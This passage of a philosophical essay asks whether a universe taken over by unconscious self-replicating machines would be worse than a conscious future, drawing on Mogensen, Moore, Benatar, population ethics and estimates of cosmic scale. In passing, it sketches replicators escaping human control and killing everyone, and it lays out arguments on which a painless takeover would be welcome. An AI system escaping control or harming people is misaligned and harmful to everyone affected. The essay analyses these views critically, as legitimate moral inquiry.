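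Mogensen thinks affect may be possible without experience. For example, the driver of an out-of-control car might discover how frightened she was only when the car stops and she sees her fingernails dug into the steering wheel. He also cites studies by Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman, who showed people happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. The faces didn't change how people said they felt, but they changed how much of a lemon-lime drink thirsty participants poured and drank. Sceptics reply that the participants may have had feelings too faint or brief to report.

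A more serious difficulty is that the drivers and thirsty volunteers in Mogensen's examples are conscious. Zershaaneh Qureshi raised this with him in an interview recorded in December 2025 for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He agreed that someone could accept all his examples and still deny that a being with no capacity for experience could have emotions, but he doesn't see why such a being couldn't have them.

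Mogensen also discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Explorers find a planet of robots that make art and raise families, and the best available science shows that they have no experiences. A scientist catches a small one and is about to cut it open when its mother begs him to stop. Kagan thinks it would obviously be wrong to go on, because the robots have preferences and act on them. Mogensen agrees that it would be wrong, but thinks we are moved by the mother's desperation, since corporations also act on preferences and we have no qualms about breaking them up. He gives the case limited weight, because most of us can't picture a desperate mother without picturing her as feeling something, so we may be reacting to feelings that Kagan's robots don't have.

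Some replicators might have affect, because it seems to be useful. When experimenters repeatedly pass a shadow over fruit flies to imitate a predator, the flies become more agitated with each pass and take tens of seconds to calm down afterwards. A replicator with enemies could benefit from a similar state. According to many theories of emotion, however, emotions involve keeping track of changes in one's own body. If these theories are right, a machine that monitored its own damage would be a better candidate for having affect than a disembodied program. Mogensen allows that the theories may describe only how emotions happen to work in animals.

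If unfelt affect can make a replicator's existence go well, it can also make that existence go badly. Mogensen suggests that aversion is the negative counterpart of desire. A galaxy of machines could be worth less than an empty one if the machines were driven by an unfelt dread of their rivals, or if they always wanted more copies than the available matter allowed. Even if the machines' lives went well, their interests might count for little against those of conscious beings, a view Mogensen told 80,000 Hours he finds intuitive but isn't sure of.

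Mogensen (2025) has since argued for a second way in which an unconscious being might matter. *Once More, Without Feeling* claims that autonomy can give a being moral status even if nothing can make it better or worse off. Autonomy here means roughly the ability to govern one's life by rational reflection, which many philosophers take to include having desires about one's own desires. Goo lacks this ability. A clever replicator might have it, but if it could seriously reconsider whether to go on copying itself, it might stop being a replicator. Autonomy may also require consciousness. Qureshi and Wiblin, summarising the interview, explain that a rational agent's beliefs probably need justification, which conscious experience might supply. If autonomy does give a machine moral status without welfare, our main duty to it is not to interfere. That could be a reason to leave an existing machine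 alone, but it isn't obviously a reason to fill a galaxy with more machines like it.

### Complexity, intelligence and knowledge

Some people who see no value in goo would hesitate to say the same of Bostrom's society because it is so intricate. Perhaps complexity is good in itself. One standard measure of an object's complexity, which the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov helped develop in the 1960s, is the length of the shortest program that produces an exact description of the object.

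On this measure, copying adds almost nothing. Ignoring their positions, *N* identical machines can be described by describing one machine and stating the number *N*, which takes about log₂ *N* binary digits. Freitas's 2^109 machines therefore need only about 109 more digits than a single machine does. Anyone who values complexity has very little reason to want a universe of goo, and some reason to regret the forests destroyed to make it.

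But the same measure gives its highest scores to randomness. A cloud of gas whose description needs a separate entry for every molecule would score higher than a civilisation of the same size, and nobody thinks the gas is more valuable. The value would therefore have to lie in *organised* complexity, but there is no agreed way to measure that, so we might end up calling organised whatever we already find impressive.

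Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of circumstances, and its usefulness depends on the goals. A pure replicator uses its intelligence to make copies. If the copies are worthless, it is hard to see why making them intelligently should be worth much, except perhaps as a kind of beauty, like the beauty people admire in a chess game. That exception again faces Moore's difficulty about beauty with no admirers.

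Knowledge is the most promising of the three as a reason to value an unconscious society. Some philosophers think that knowing important truths benefits you whether or not you enjoy it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Mogensen counts the deep structure of the universe among these truths, but not other people's phone numbers. He adds that if a corporation can know how many widgets it makes, knowledge may not need consciousness. Goo contains little information beyond instructions for building itself, but an unconscious society might understand physics far better than we ever will. On this view, such a society's existence would be good, possibly very good.

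Sidgwick would have objected that knowledge can exist only in minds, as he says in a passage Moore quotes. Whether that rules out machines depends on what counts as a mind. A library of astronomy books doesn't know anything, but a machine that uses the same information to predict eclipses and correct its own mistakes comes closer to knowing something. Moore would have replied that knowledge has little or no value by itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he took this view in *Principia Ethica*, though he treated knowledge as a necessary part of appreciating beauty that really exists.

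Moore's principle of organic unities could explain how knowledge has value in a conscious life but none in an unconscious replicator. Moore used the principle to argue against Sidgwick that even if nothing is good without pleasure, pleasure need not be the only good. Love or the awareness of beauty could add value when pleasure is present, even if neither is worth anything alone. Knowledge could work the same way, so that a map of every star has value in an astronomer's life but not in a machine that feels nothing. This view is consistent, but it doesn't explain why knowledge needs experience to have value. It probably won't persuade someone who thinks that understanding the universe is magnificent in itself.

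### Whatever wins

Someone could also value replicators just for having won. On this view, if replicators displaced us, they must have been better than us, and our regret is only bias towards the losing side. Goo and the intricate society are equally valuable by this standard, because only winning counts.

Bostrom replies with the example of a plague that kills all mammals. The plague would have proved fitter than the mammals, but hardly anyone would think the world was better without them. Who wins can also depend on details of the environment that have nothing to do with merit. Goo might overrun a planet with no defences but fail on one with detectors. If winning showed merit, the goo would be less deserving on the second planet, even though the goo itself was the same.

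Moore also objected more generally to philosophers such as Herbert Spencer who drew their ethics from evolution. He argued that even when we know something is highly evolved, we can sensibly ask whether it is good, so "highly evolved" and "good" can't mean the same thing. Critics answer that two terms can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing, as "water" and "H₂O" do. But the plague is a reason to doubt that fitness and goodness are the same property.

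Some people have made statements that resemble this argument. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), an essay by Scott Alexander, describes a quarrel between Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk. At Musk's birthday party in 2015, Page reportedly called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Alexander also quotes a website of the effective accelerationists, who want to speed up technological progress. The website declares "faith in the adaptation process" and no affinity for biological humans. This comes closer than Page's complaint to treating fitness as merit. Page's complaint, at least as reported, could mean only that digital beings might matter as much as we do. Most people who think that value requires experience would accept that if the beings were conscious.

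Alexander first thought the two camps had irreconcilable values, but then found he could imagine stories that would put him on either side. In the optimistic story, machines rather like us spread through the galaxy with their own art and politics, and remember humanity fondly. In the pessimistic story, an unconscious machine kills everyone, then expands as a cloud of nanobots that turns the galaxy into paperclips. It does no science except to improve its paperclip technology. Apart from the paperclips, the pessimistic story is very nearly an unconscious replicator takeover.

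Machines end up in charge in both stories, so the difference between them must lie elsewhere. Alexander would want successors to be conscious, and says that erasing consciousness from the universe forever feels like a loss, "maybe a total loss". He would be more willing to accept them if they were clearly many distinct individuals. He also hopes they would have art, philosophy and curiosity, and worries that ruthless optimisation for a single goal could remove these. Goo would meet none of these conditions. An unconscious society might contain distinct individuals and do a good deal of physics, since physics is useful for nearly any goal, but it would still lack consciousness.

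Even a successor that passed all these tests would leave Alexander uneasy. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than us and presumably conscious, with their own hopes and dreams. Alexander bets that even Page would say we should stop them if we found a way. He thinks this is because people have rights to life, liberty and property, which a superior civilisation would respect. He would be most willing to accept machine successors that didn't want to replace us by force. This condition concerns how a takeover happens. A conquest could be wrong even if the conquerors' civilisation turned out to be splendid, and avoiding force wouldn't make an unconscious civilisation any better.

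### What would reverse the ranking

A conscious future can contain nearly everything that, according to these arguments, could give the replicators value. Conscious people can live among beautiful things, keep forests alive, get what they want and learn physics. So even if unconscious things have some value, that alone doesn't make a universe of replicators better than a conscious future. The replicators would need to have much more of what is valuable, or something valuable that a conscious future can't have.

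On Moore's considered view, beauty would add at most a little value to a universe of unconscious replicators, and ugly replicators would be slightly worse than nothing. Organised complexity and knowledge could make an intricate society of replicators more valuable, but would add little to the value of grey goo. They would reverse the ranking only for someone who valued knowledge so much that they preferred a universe with more knowledge and no conscious beings to a happy one with less knowledge. Autonomy gives us reasons to leave certain machines alone, but has little bearing on which universe is better.

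If fitness were the measure of value, a universe taken over by unconscious replicators would be better than a conscious future because the replicators had won. But the conscious future would be better if conscious beings had won, so no one can use this measure beforehand to decide which outcome to hope for.

Valuing life in itself could also make a universe of unconscious replicators better than a conscious future, if we count individuals equally and add up their value. The matter in one human body could make an enormous number of microbes or self-replicating machines. Taylor wouldn't add up value across individuals. Mautner wouldn't count the machines, but his ethics might still imply that a galaxy of bacteria is better than a smaller population of contented people.

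The argument from unfelt desires is the hardest to dismiss, because it could rank a universe of unconscious replicators above a conscious future without treating every microbe as our equal. Suppose the resources that support one conscious being could support *k* unconscious ones with equally satisfied desires, and that each unconscious being's satisfaction counts for a fraction *d* of a conscious being's. If only desires count, the replicators' universe is better when *k* × *d* is greater than 1. If doing without consciousness saves a tenth of the resources, *k* is about 1.11, and *d* must be greater than 0.9. If it saves 99.9 per cent, *k* is 1,000, and *d* only has to be greater than 0.001. Someone who follows Mogensen in giving unconscious interests little weight could therefore still find that they add up to more than ours. Someone who thinks that conscious interests always come first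 would reject this calculation, however many replicators had their desires satisfied.

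## Suffering, and whether a conscious future is better than none

If a universe of unconscious replicators is worth zero, a conscious future is better only if its value is above zero. Any real conscious future would contain some pain, perhaps a great deal, so we need a way to weigh good lives against bad ones. Population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different people in them, offers several. These differ even on whether a very happy future is better than an empty one.

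### Totalism and critical levels

Totalism holds that the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare, where zero marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. One person's happiness can therefore make up for another's misery. Unconscious replicators have no welfare, so a conscious future is better than one with only replicators whenever its sum is positive.

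Total welfare can be positive even if every life is barely worth living. A billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of 10^11. A trillion people with a welfare of 0.2 each, which is barely worth living, have a total of 2 × 10^11, so under totalism the trillion is better. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. If the days of Gómez-Emilsson's bored software workers were faintly pleasant, then under totalism enough of these workers would be better than a smaller civilisation of people who loved their lives, which is hard to accept.

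One response is to adopt a critical-level view, on which a life adds value only so far as its welfare *w* exceeds some threshold *c*. The value of an outcome is then the sum of (*w* − *c*) across everyone in it. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay urging humanity to think carefully before it settles space, contrasts such views with totalism. If *c* is 1, the billion people have a total value of about 9.9 × 10^10 and the trillion have −8 × 10^11, so the billion are now the better population and the trillion are worse than a universe of replicators.

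But every one of the trillion has a life worth living, so it is odd to prefer goo to them. A critical level can also imply that adding one tormented person is less bad than adding 200 people whose lives are all slightly good. One person with a welfare of −100 lowers the total by 101, while 200 people with a welfare of 0.2 each lower it by 160. Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, mentions a milder option, a neutral range in which new lives count neither for nor against an outcome. Lives above the range add value. If the trillion lives were within the range, their universe would be as good as the replicators', and the universe with the billion would still be better than both.

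### Negative utilitarianism

Karl Popper proposed that moral thinking should aim at "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" and leave the promotion of happiness aside. Philosophers now use *negative utilitarianism* for the strict view that our only moral aim should be to minimise suffering. On that view, no conscious future can have a value above zero. A conscious future without suffering would be only as good as one taken over by unconscious replicators, and any suffering, even a single toothache, would make it worse.

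In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and a negative utilitarian ruler would have a duty to use it. Smart thought we would certainly call this wicked. He also noted that, on the same view, painless murder would benefit the victim, and a state could license the killing of children as long as it was careful about side effects.

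Popper had two other principles, roughly "tolerate the tolerant" and "no tyranny", which might seem to restrain the ruler. Smart replied that we oppose even benevolent tyranny because it leads to misery in the long run, and that after the explosion no one would be left to suffer.

Unconscious replicators would end suffering more thoroughly than Smart's weapon. A bomb that killed only humans would leave the animals, whose descendants might build another civilisation. If replicators held nearly all the matter and energy, new sufferers would have hardly anything to live on. So a negative utilitarian should welcome a painless takeover, and even a painful one if it prevented more pain than it caused.

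Knutsson (2017) answers that the people who press this objection usually hold a theory with the same problem. Ordinary utilitarians want the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering. Their theory implies that it would be right to kill everyone on Earth and put slightly happier beings in their place, even if Earth were already a paradise. Knutsson finds this worse, because killing to stop something terrible, as when a vet puts down an animal in agony, seems easier to defend than killing to make room for extra happiness.

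His reply at least stops ordinary utilitarians from treating the killing as a special problem for negative utilitarianism. It is less effective against someone who believes that people have a right not to be killed, since that person rejects both theories. It also doesn't change how negative utilitarianism ranks outcomes. Even when nobody is killed, the theory ranks a universe of goo above a paradise in which each person has one mild headache a century.

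Knutsson accepts this kind of result because he thinks positive wellbeing doesn't exist. When we say that recovering from an illness was good for someone, he would take us to mean only that the person would otherwise have been worse off. A happy afternoon would then be one in which nothing was wrong. Some contentment may be like that, but falling in love seems to involve more than the absence of problems.

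### Benatar's asymmetry

The philosopher David Benatar agrees that pleasure is good but arrives at nearly the same ranking. His argument, which he defends against several critics in *Every Conceivable Harm*, has four premises.

1. Pain is bad when it is present.
2. Pleasure is good when it is present.
3. The absence of pain is good, even if nobody is there to enjoy the absence.
4. The absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it.

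Benatar argues that never existing has an advantage over existing, because it involves no pain. Existing has no offsetting advantage, because when a person never exists, the missing pleasure deprives nobody and so isn't bad. He concludes that coming into existence is always a harm if the life contains any pain, however much pleasure it also contains. By that reasoning, an unconscious universe is better than a conscious one that is wonderful for nearly everyone nearly all the time.

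Few people find the premises obvious enough to justify such a conclusion, so Benatar supports them indirectly. He thinks the asymmetry best explains four common beliefs. The first is that we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. The second is that it is odd to have a child for that child's own sake, but not odd to avoid having one for that reason. The third is that we can regret, for a child's sake, having created a child who suffers, but can't regret in the same way never having had a happy child. The fourth is that we are sad about people suffering in distant places, but not about the happy people missing from uninhabited planets.

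The last of these comes closest to the case of replicators, since a galaxy of unconscious machines also has nobody living on its planets. It isn't decisive, because a person can feel no grief over an empty planet and still think it would be better with a flourishing civilisation on it. Similarly, nobody mourns the symphonies Mozart would have written at fifty, though it would have been good to have them.

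Benatar's argument also has an internal difficulty. He explains that absent pain is good only in the sense that it is better than the pain that would have been there, judged by the interests of the person who would have felt it. But by the same standard, the presence of pleasure is better than its absence. Existing then has an advantage, and we have to ask how much pleasure and pain there would be. Benatar insists that the missing pleasure isn't worse, because nobody is deprived of it, but the same reasoning implies that the missing pain isn't better, because nobody is relieved by its absence.

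Thaddeus Metz, one of the critics Benatar answers, argues that even if we grant Benatar's four premises, we need to know how much pleasure and pain a life contains. Benatar seems right that we don't, because an option with an advantage is better than one with none, however small the advantage. If Benatar's argument fails, it is because there is no good reason to treat the absence of pain differently from the absence of pleasure.

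### No reason to create happy people

Many philosophers accept the first of Benatar's four common beliefs without accepting the rest of his argument. Jan Narveson discussed it in 1967, and others later named it the Procreation Asymmetry. As Frick puts it, we have a strong moral reason not to create a life that wouldn't be worth living, but no moral reason to create a life just because it would be worth living. The first half is hard to deny. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* describes a button that would create a man called Zeke, who would suffer for sixty years and never be happy. Pressing it would clearly be wrong, even though Zeke doesn't exist yet.

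Ordinary practice seems to support the second half too. Frick quotes the philosopher John Broome on road safety. A person saved from a fatal accident may have children, who may have children of their own, and the wellbeing of these descendants will usually far exceed that of the person saved. Yet nobody counts the descendants' wellbeing when deciding whether to build a roundabout. Broome argued for years against treating the addition of people as neutral, but admitted that he still felt the intuition strongly.

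The hard part is explaining why suffering should count when happiness doesn't. Frick compares creating people with making promises. If you make a promise, you have a reason to keep it, but you have no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. Likewise, he thinks our reasons to make people's lives go well are conditional on those people existing. Roughly, we should ensure that *if* a person exists, her life goes well. Creating a happy person or creating nobody meets this condition, but creating Zeke violates it.

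*Against Conditional Beneficence* objects that this account assumes the asymmetry from the start. Frick allows that Zeke's suffering in one possible world can give us a reason, in a world where Zeke doesn't exist, not to bring that world about. Somebody's flourishing in a possible world could likewise be a reason in favour of it, but Frick counts only the reasons against. The promise comparison shows that a reason can work that way, but it leaves open whether our reasons to care about happiness do. Bykvist and Campbell (2025) also criticise Frick's account in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, though they find his account more plausible than earlier attempts.

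The asymmetry uncomfortably implies that, if we consider only the welfare of people we might create, a future of perfectly happy lives is no better than a universe of goo. Adding one Zeke to a trillion contented people makes the conscious future worse than the goo, because his misery counts against it while their contentment doesn't count in its favor. Frick denies that his view leads to Benatar's opposition to having children. He holds that it is compatible with moral concern for humanity's long-term survival, and he discusses an argument that humanity has intrinsic value. Someone who believes humanity has intrinsic value could prefer the conscious future for that reason, rather than because the new people would be happy.

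In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit thought it would probably be very much worse if there were no future people. He allowed that principles denying this are not obviously mistaken, since we may doubt that anything can be bad if it is bad for no one. His non-identity problem makes this doubt harder to maintain. Suppose we could choose policies that lead to either a splendid civilisation or a mediocre one, and our choice changes who meets whom, so that entirely different people are born. The mediocre civilisation is worse for nobody, because its members would otherwise never have existed, yet most people think it would be wrong to choose it.

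Frick says that accounts of the asymmetry have repeatedly had trouble with this problem, and he thinks his own can solve it. Even so, his solution gives us a reason to make a conscious future very good if there is going to be one, but no reason to have one instead of the replicators. *It's Good to Create Happy People* rejects the asymmetry altogether and concludes that avoiding extinction is extremely important because of all the happy people who could then exist.

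### Killing people and never creating them

Replicators could take over the universe in different ways. They might escape human control and kill everyone on Earth. Or people might gradually stop having children, and machines they left behind might start spreading a thousand years after the last person died. The universe ends up the same in both cases, but someone can consistently be horrified by the first history and see nothing wrong with the second.

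| View | People die out peacefully, and replicators spread later | Replicators kill everybody painlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Totalism | Bad if later lives would have been good on balance | Also costs living people whatever good years they had left |
| Critical-level views | Bad if later lives would have exceeded the threshold on balance | Also costs living people whatever good years they had left |
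| Negative utilitarianism | Good if later people would have suffered at all | Good |
| Benatar's view | Good | Wrong |
| No reason to create happy people | The missing happy lives are no loss | Bad for the people killed |

According to Crooked Timber's *Better Never to Have Been* (2008), Benatar believes there is a powerful moral reason to try to bring about human extinction, but only by permissible means such as not having children, and not by murder. Sullivan-Bissett argues in *Better to Return Whence We Came* that if human life is as bad as Benatar describes, most people would also be better off dying. Benatar could still say that nobody may make that decision for them, but then a lethal takeover would be wrong because it overrode people's choices, not because of what they lost by dying.

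If only existing people count, the value of preventing a lethal takeover can be measured in the years of life they would otherwise lose. Bostrom once estimated that sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of the six billion or so people then alive, or 240 billion years in total. That is an enormous loss, but a totalist would think it tiny compared with the loss of all the lives that might have come later.

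Carl Shulman argues in *Person-affecting views may be dominated* (2019) that this understates what existing people have to lose. Technology might extend their lives so much that they could enjoy the distant future themselves. He quotes Bostrom, who makes the same point and suggests that we shouldn't put the chance of the breakthroughs coming in time below, say, 1 per cent. If a person has a 1 per cent chance of living for a billion years, the expected gain is 10 million years, or 250,000 times the 40 years in the first estimate. Even a small chance of such a long life is therefore enough to make a takeover catastrophic on a view that gives future generations no weight.

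The argument also changes what a person should do. A totalist can accept a delay of centuries if it makes a good future more likely. Someone who cares only about people alive today has to weigh safety against speed, as Bostrom pointed out, because with every decade of delay some of those people will die before they can benefit. A very long life also isn't necessarily good for them, because if the conscious future turned out badly, they might have to endure much more of it.

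Shulman adds two stranger possibilities. If a person could split into two minds, and both counted as the original, the people alive today could multiply until they filled a galaxy. On a rival theory of personal identity, splitting is death, so they could not multiply this way. The second possibility is that there are aliens so far away that nothing we do now can affect which of them are born before a signal from Earth arrives. Those aliens will exist whatever we choose, so they count even on views that ignore people whose existence depends on our choices. Shulman imagines a human civilisation reaching them and helping them. Expanding replicators could reach them too, so a takeover that seemed from Earth only to prevent new lives might kill a great many existing beings.

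### How likely a good future has to be

On any view that lets happiness outweigh suffering, the conscious future is a gamble. Suppose it turns out well with probability *p* and then has value *G*. Otherwise it turns out badly and has value −*B*. Its expected value, the average of the possible values weighted by how likely they are, is

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*B*.

This is above zero when *pG* is greater than *B* − *pB*, which rearranges to

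*p* > *B*/(*G* + *B*).

If the good future is as good as the bad one is bad, *G* and *B* are both 1 and the break-even probability of the good outcome is 50 per cent. If *G* stays at 1 and *B* is 10, the break-even probability rises to 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If *B* is 100, it is about 99 per cent.

*B* could be 10 for two different reasons. The bad future might contain ten times as much suffering as the good one contains happiness, perhaps because agony can be more intense than joy. Or the amounts might be equal, but the person comparing them might think suffering matters ten times as much. People who agree about every fact can therefore disagree about the gamble, and someone who requires a 91 per cent chance of the good future isn't necessarily more pessimistic about the facts than someone who requires 50 per cent.

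The other views fit the same formula. For a negative utilitarian, *G* is zero, so *p* would have to exceed 100 per cent. The same is true for someone who thinks happy lives add nothing and sees no other value in humanity's survival. A critical level subtracts *c* from a future's value for each person in it. Suppose the two futures contain equally many people and this lowers the value of each future by 0.5. If *G* = *B* = 1 before the subtraction, the good future is then worth 0.5 and the bad one −1.5, so the break-even point rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

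A third possibility is that a conscious future has roughly zero value, for instance because it loses to replicators soon after it begins. Whether the gamble is worthwhile therefore depends on how likely good futures are compared with bad ones. With *G* = 1 and *B* = 10, good futures have to be more than ten times as likely as bad ones. A 46 per cent chance of a good future would be enough if there were only a 4 per cent chance of a bad one and a 50 per cent chance of one with roughly zero value. If the replicators might suffer, the alternative to the gamble has negative expected value, which makes the gamble look better.

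### Whether the future is likely to be good

Brauner and Grosse-Holz start *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* by asking what would happen if today's world spread into space. Most people seem to find their lives worth living. Farmed animals probably have bad lives on average, since about 93 per cent of them live on factory farms. Wild animals are by far the largest group, with at least 100 million insects and spiders for every human. Many small species produce huge numbers of young, most of which soon die painfully.

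The result then depends on how much an insect counts. Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a model in which the future comes out positive if each creature's welfare counts in proportion to its number of neurons, and negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. If a person has a million times as many neurons as an insect, the person counts as much as a million insects under the first rule, but only as much as a thousand under the second. They had little confidence in several of the model's other inputs and noted that changing those could also reverse the result. The extrapolation deserves little weight, particularly since nobody knows whether settlers would take wild animals with them.

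Their second, more general argument is that the beings who control the future will have powerful tools, so much depends on what they want. They might want what we would want after careful reflection, things we consider neutral, or what we consider bad. The third seems much less likely than the other two, because there are countless possible aims and only a few are the reverse of ours. People sometimes want others to suffer, but far more often they want them to be well. If this is right, future beings will probably create more good than bad on purpose.

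Future beings could do terrible things by accident. People built factory farms because they wanted meat, not because they wanted animals to suffer. Future beings might similarly create vast numbers of digital minds as tools and ignore how those minds feel. Brauner and Grosse-Holz hope that even a little benevolence would outweigh this, because a mind designed to be happy would produce far more welfare from the same resources than a mind designed for work would gain or lose as a side effect. They conclude that the expected value of settling space is positive on most views that value welfare, though not on an overwhelming majority of them. It is negative only for people who give suffering considerably more weight than happiness.

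Pessimists have several replies. Factory farming and life in the wild are probably the two largest sources of suffering today, and both result more from indifference than from malice, which suggests that a lack of cruel intentions does little to prevent suffering. The beings most at risk in future may be simple digital minds, which would be easy to copy and unable to bargain or escape. A civilisation with enormous computing power might create them for experiments, for entertainment, or to threaten a rival who cares what happens to them. A small part of that computing power would be enough to cause more suffering than there has ever been. Pessimists also suspect that bad lives are easier to make than good ones, since a single problem can spoil an otherwise good life.

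Brauner and Grosse-Holz report a related doubt from Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering. He observes that humane values have only mild control over the world now, and would be surprised if they had much more in the far future. History gives this some support. *For A Deep Reflection* points out that if people had settled space a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them, and that today we might take factory farms. But most of the world has since abolished slavery, and it isn't clear which part of this history is the better guide to the future.

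Pessimists' numbers are informal. One guess is that settling space has about a 70 per cent chance of being bad on balance. If the good and bad outcomes are the same size, the expected value is 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4, and the chance of a good outcome would have to rise from 30 to 50 per cent to break even. Another estimate came from scoring a long list of arguments on both sides and combining the scores by different methods. The total was highly negative about 30 per cent of the time, weakly negative 40 per cent, weakly positive 30 per cent and almost never highly positive. These figures reflect how strongly particular people felt about particular arguments, and they are no better tested than the optimists' figures. The sign of the total also changes with the method of combining scores, which is a good reason not to rely on either side's figures.

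One of the optimists' arguments doesn't apply to a replicator takeover. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that if humanity died out, another civilisation might eventually colonise space and do it worse, so even people who are pessimistic about a human future have some reason to keep humanity going. This argument assumes that human extinction would leave space open to other colonists. Replicators that already held nearly everything would keep other colonists out, and a pessimist might count that in the replicators' favour.

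A conscious civilisation could also decide to stop expanding if it discovered that expansion would do more harm than good. This gives us some reason to survive and leave the question to our descendants. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled the value of keeping this option and found that it was worth only about 0.07 when the future's value had a 90 per cent chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9. The value is small because descendants wise and selfless enough to stop would probably have made a decent future anyway, while indifferent or malicious ones would carry on. Stopping may also be impossible in practice once self-copying probes are on their way to other stars. Still, the option would favour a conscious future for someone who thinks the gamble is otherwise exactly even, because a universe of unconscious replicators would have nobody left to reconsider.

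## Scale, duration and what a takeover would rule out

A conscious future can be good in every year and still amount to little if it is small or soon over. The simplest way to take account of size and length is to add up the value of every year:

*V* = Σ *R*(*t*) × *q*(*t*)

Here *R*(*t*) is the amount of resources in use in year *t*, and *q*(*t*) is the value each unit of resources yields. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord likewise represents the value of the future as the area under a curve whose height is how well things are going at each moment. Unconscious replicators could make *R* enormous, but if value requires experience, their *q* is zero and so is the sum.

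Suppose one future yields 100 units of value a year for a thousand years, while another yields 1 unit a year for a billion years. The short future totals 100,000 units and the long one a billion, so the long future is worth 10,000 times as much, even though each year of it is worth only a hundredth as much. The short future would have to last 10 million years to match that total.

Replicators might end a good future at any time. Suppose the yearly risk of being overrun is a constant *h*. The chance of lasting *t* years is then (1 − *h*)^*t*, and summing these chances over every *t* from zero onwards gives an expected duration of 1/*h* years. If *h* is one in a thousand, the expected duration is about a thousand years, with an even chance that the end comes within 693 years. An expected duration of a billion years would require a yearly risk of one in a billion.

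If each year yields *v* units and the annual risk is *h*, the expected total is *v*/*h*. Halving the risk permanently is therefore worth as much as doubling the quality of every year. A temporary reduction is worth much less. Removing the risk completely for the next hundred years adds only a hundred years to the expected duration, because the old risk then returns.

But nobody knows what *h* is, or whether it would stay constant. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that it stays at one in a thousand and a 1 per cent chance that it soon falls permanently to one in a billion. The expected duration is then about 10 million years, nearly all of it from the 1 per cent chance. Someone who thinks civilisation will probably be overrun fairly soon can therefore still think its expected duration is enormous, as long as they think lasting safety is possible.

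### Astronomical waste

Stars burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the energy. In 2003 Bostrom called this loss astronomical waste and estimated how many human lives the energy could support. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. He assumed that computers built around a star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and that a human brain performs at most about 10^17. The computers around each star could then run 10^25 human minds, for a total of 10^38 across the supercluster. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10^38 fewer lives, or roughly 10^29 fewer for each second.

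His more cautious estimate excludes simulated people. If each star supported 10 billion biological humans, the supercluster would hold 10^23 of them, and the loss would still be more than 10 trillion lives a second.

The larger estimate assumes that software can be conscious. If it can't, a supercluster full of simulated people would be another unconscious society, and only the cautious estimate would count. Both estimates assume that settling space on this scale is possible and that the lives would be worth living. Bostrom also assumes that a life counts for no less because many others exist or because it comes later, so the loss of value is proportional to the number of lives lost. He thinks these last two assumptions can be relaxed somewhat, as long as a significant part of what matters still adds up across lives.

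Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should put safety before speed, even though the losses from delay seem to favour hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays we can realistically affect last for years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so raising the chance that we settle space at all by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least that long.

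In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord gives another reason to doubt that faster progress is always better. If every future advance arrives a year early and humanity's end date stays the same, people get an extra year at the highest level they reach. But if some technology causes the end, such as a self-copying machine that nobody can stop, the end may come a year early too. Ord argues that in that case the speed-up can do more harm than good.

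### How far expansion could reach

Bostrom's supercluster is only a small part of the reachable universe. The physicist Jay Olson, in *Capturing the cosmos*, describes automated spacecraft that land on a suitable world, build copies of themselves and send the copies on. If someone launched one late this century, he thinks its descendants could spread as follows:

| Time after launch | Extent of the expansion |
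|---|---|
| 1,000 years | Every star visible to the naked eye |
| Under a million years | The whole Milky Way |
| 20 million years | The local group of galaxies |
| About 19 billion years | Galaxies fall to the expansion at the fastest rate, which then declines |
| The very distant future | The expansion reaches its last galaxy |

Because space is expanding, there is a limit to how many galaxies probes could reach. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines the *event horizon* as the distance light can travel from now until the end of the universe. Probes moving at almost the speed of light could reach galaxies that are now up to about 16 billion light-years away. The distance a probe could reach is proportional to its speed, so probes at half the speed of light would reach half as far and cover one-eighth of the volume. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay in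 the series *Better Futures*, puts the number of galaxies our civilisation could affect at 20 billion.

Baum (2016), in *The Ethics of Outer Space*, estimates how much energy a civilisation could collect in space. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's radiation, so a civilisation that collected all the Sun's output could be about a billion times larger than one on Earth. Collecting the output of a billion stars would multiply the energy by another billion. The stars should also shine for about 100,000 times longer than the Earth stays habitable. Altogether this comes to 10^23 times the energy available on Earth, without counting most of the stars in our own galaxy.

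Waiting makes little difference on this scale. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates a horizon of 16.7 billion light-years. Measured in today's distances, it shrinks by one light-year a year, which removes about one part in 5.6 billion of the reachable volume, or three or four of its 20 billion galaxies. A one-percentage-point improvement in the chance of a good future would therefore make up for more than 50 million years of delay, which strengthens Bostrom's conclusion.

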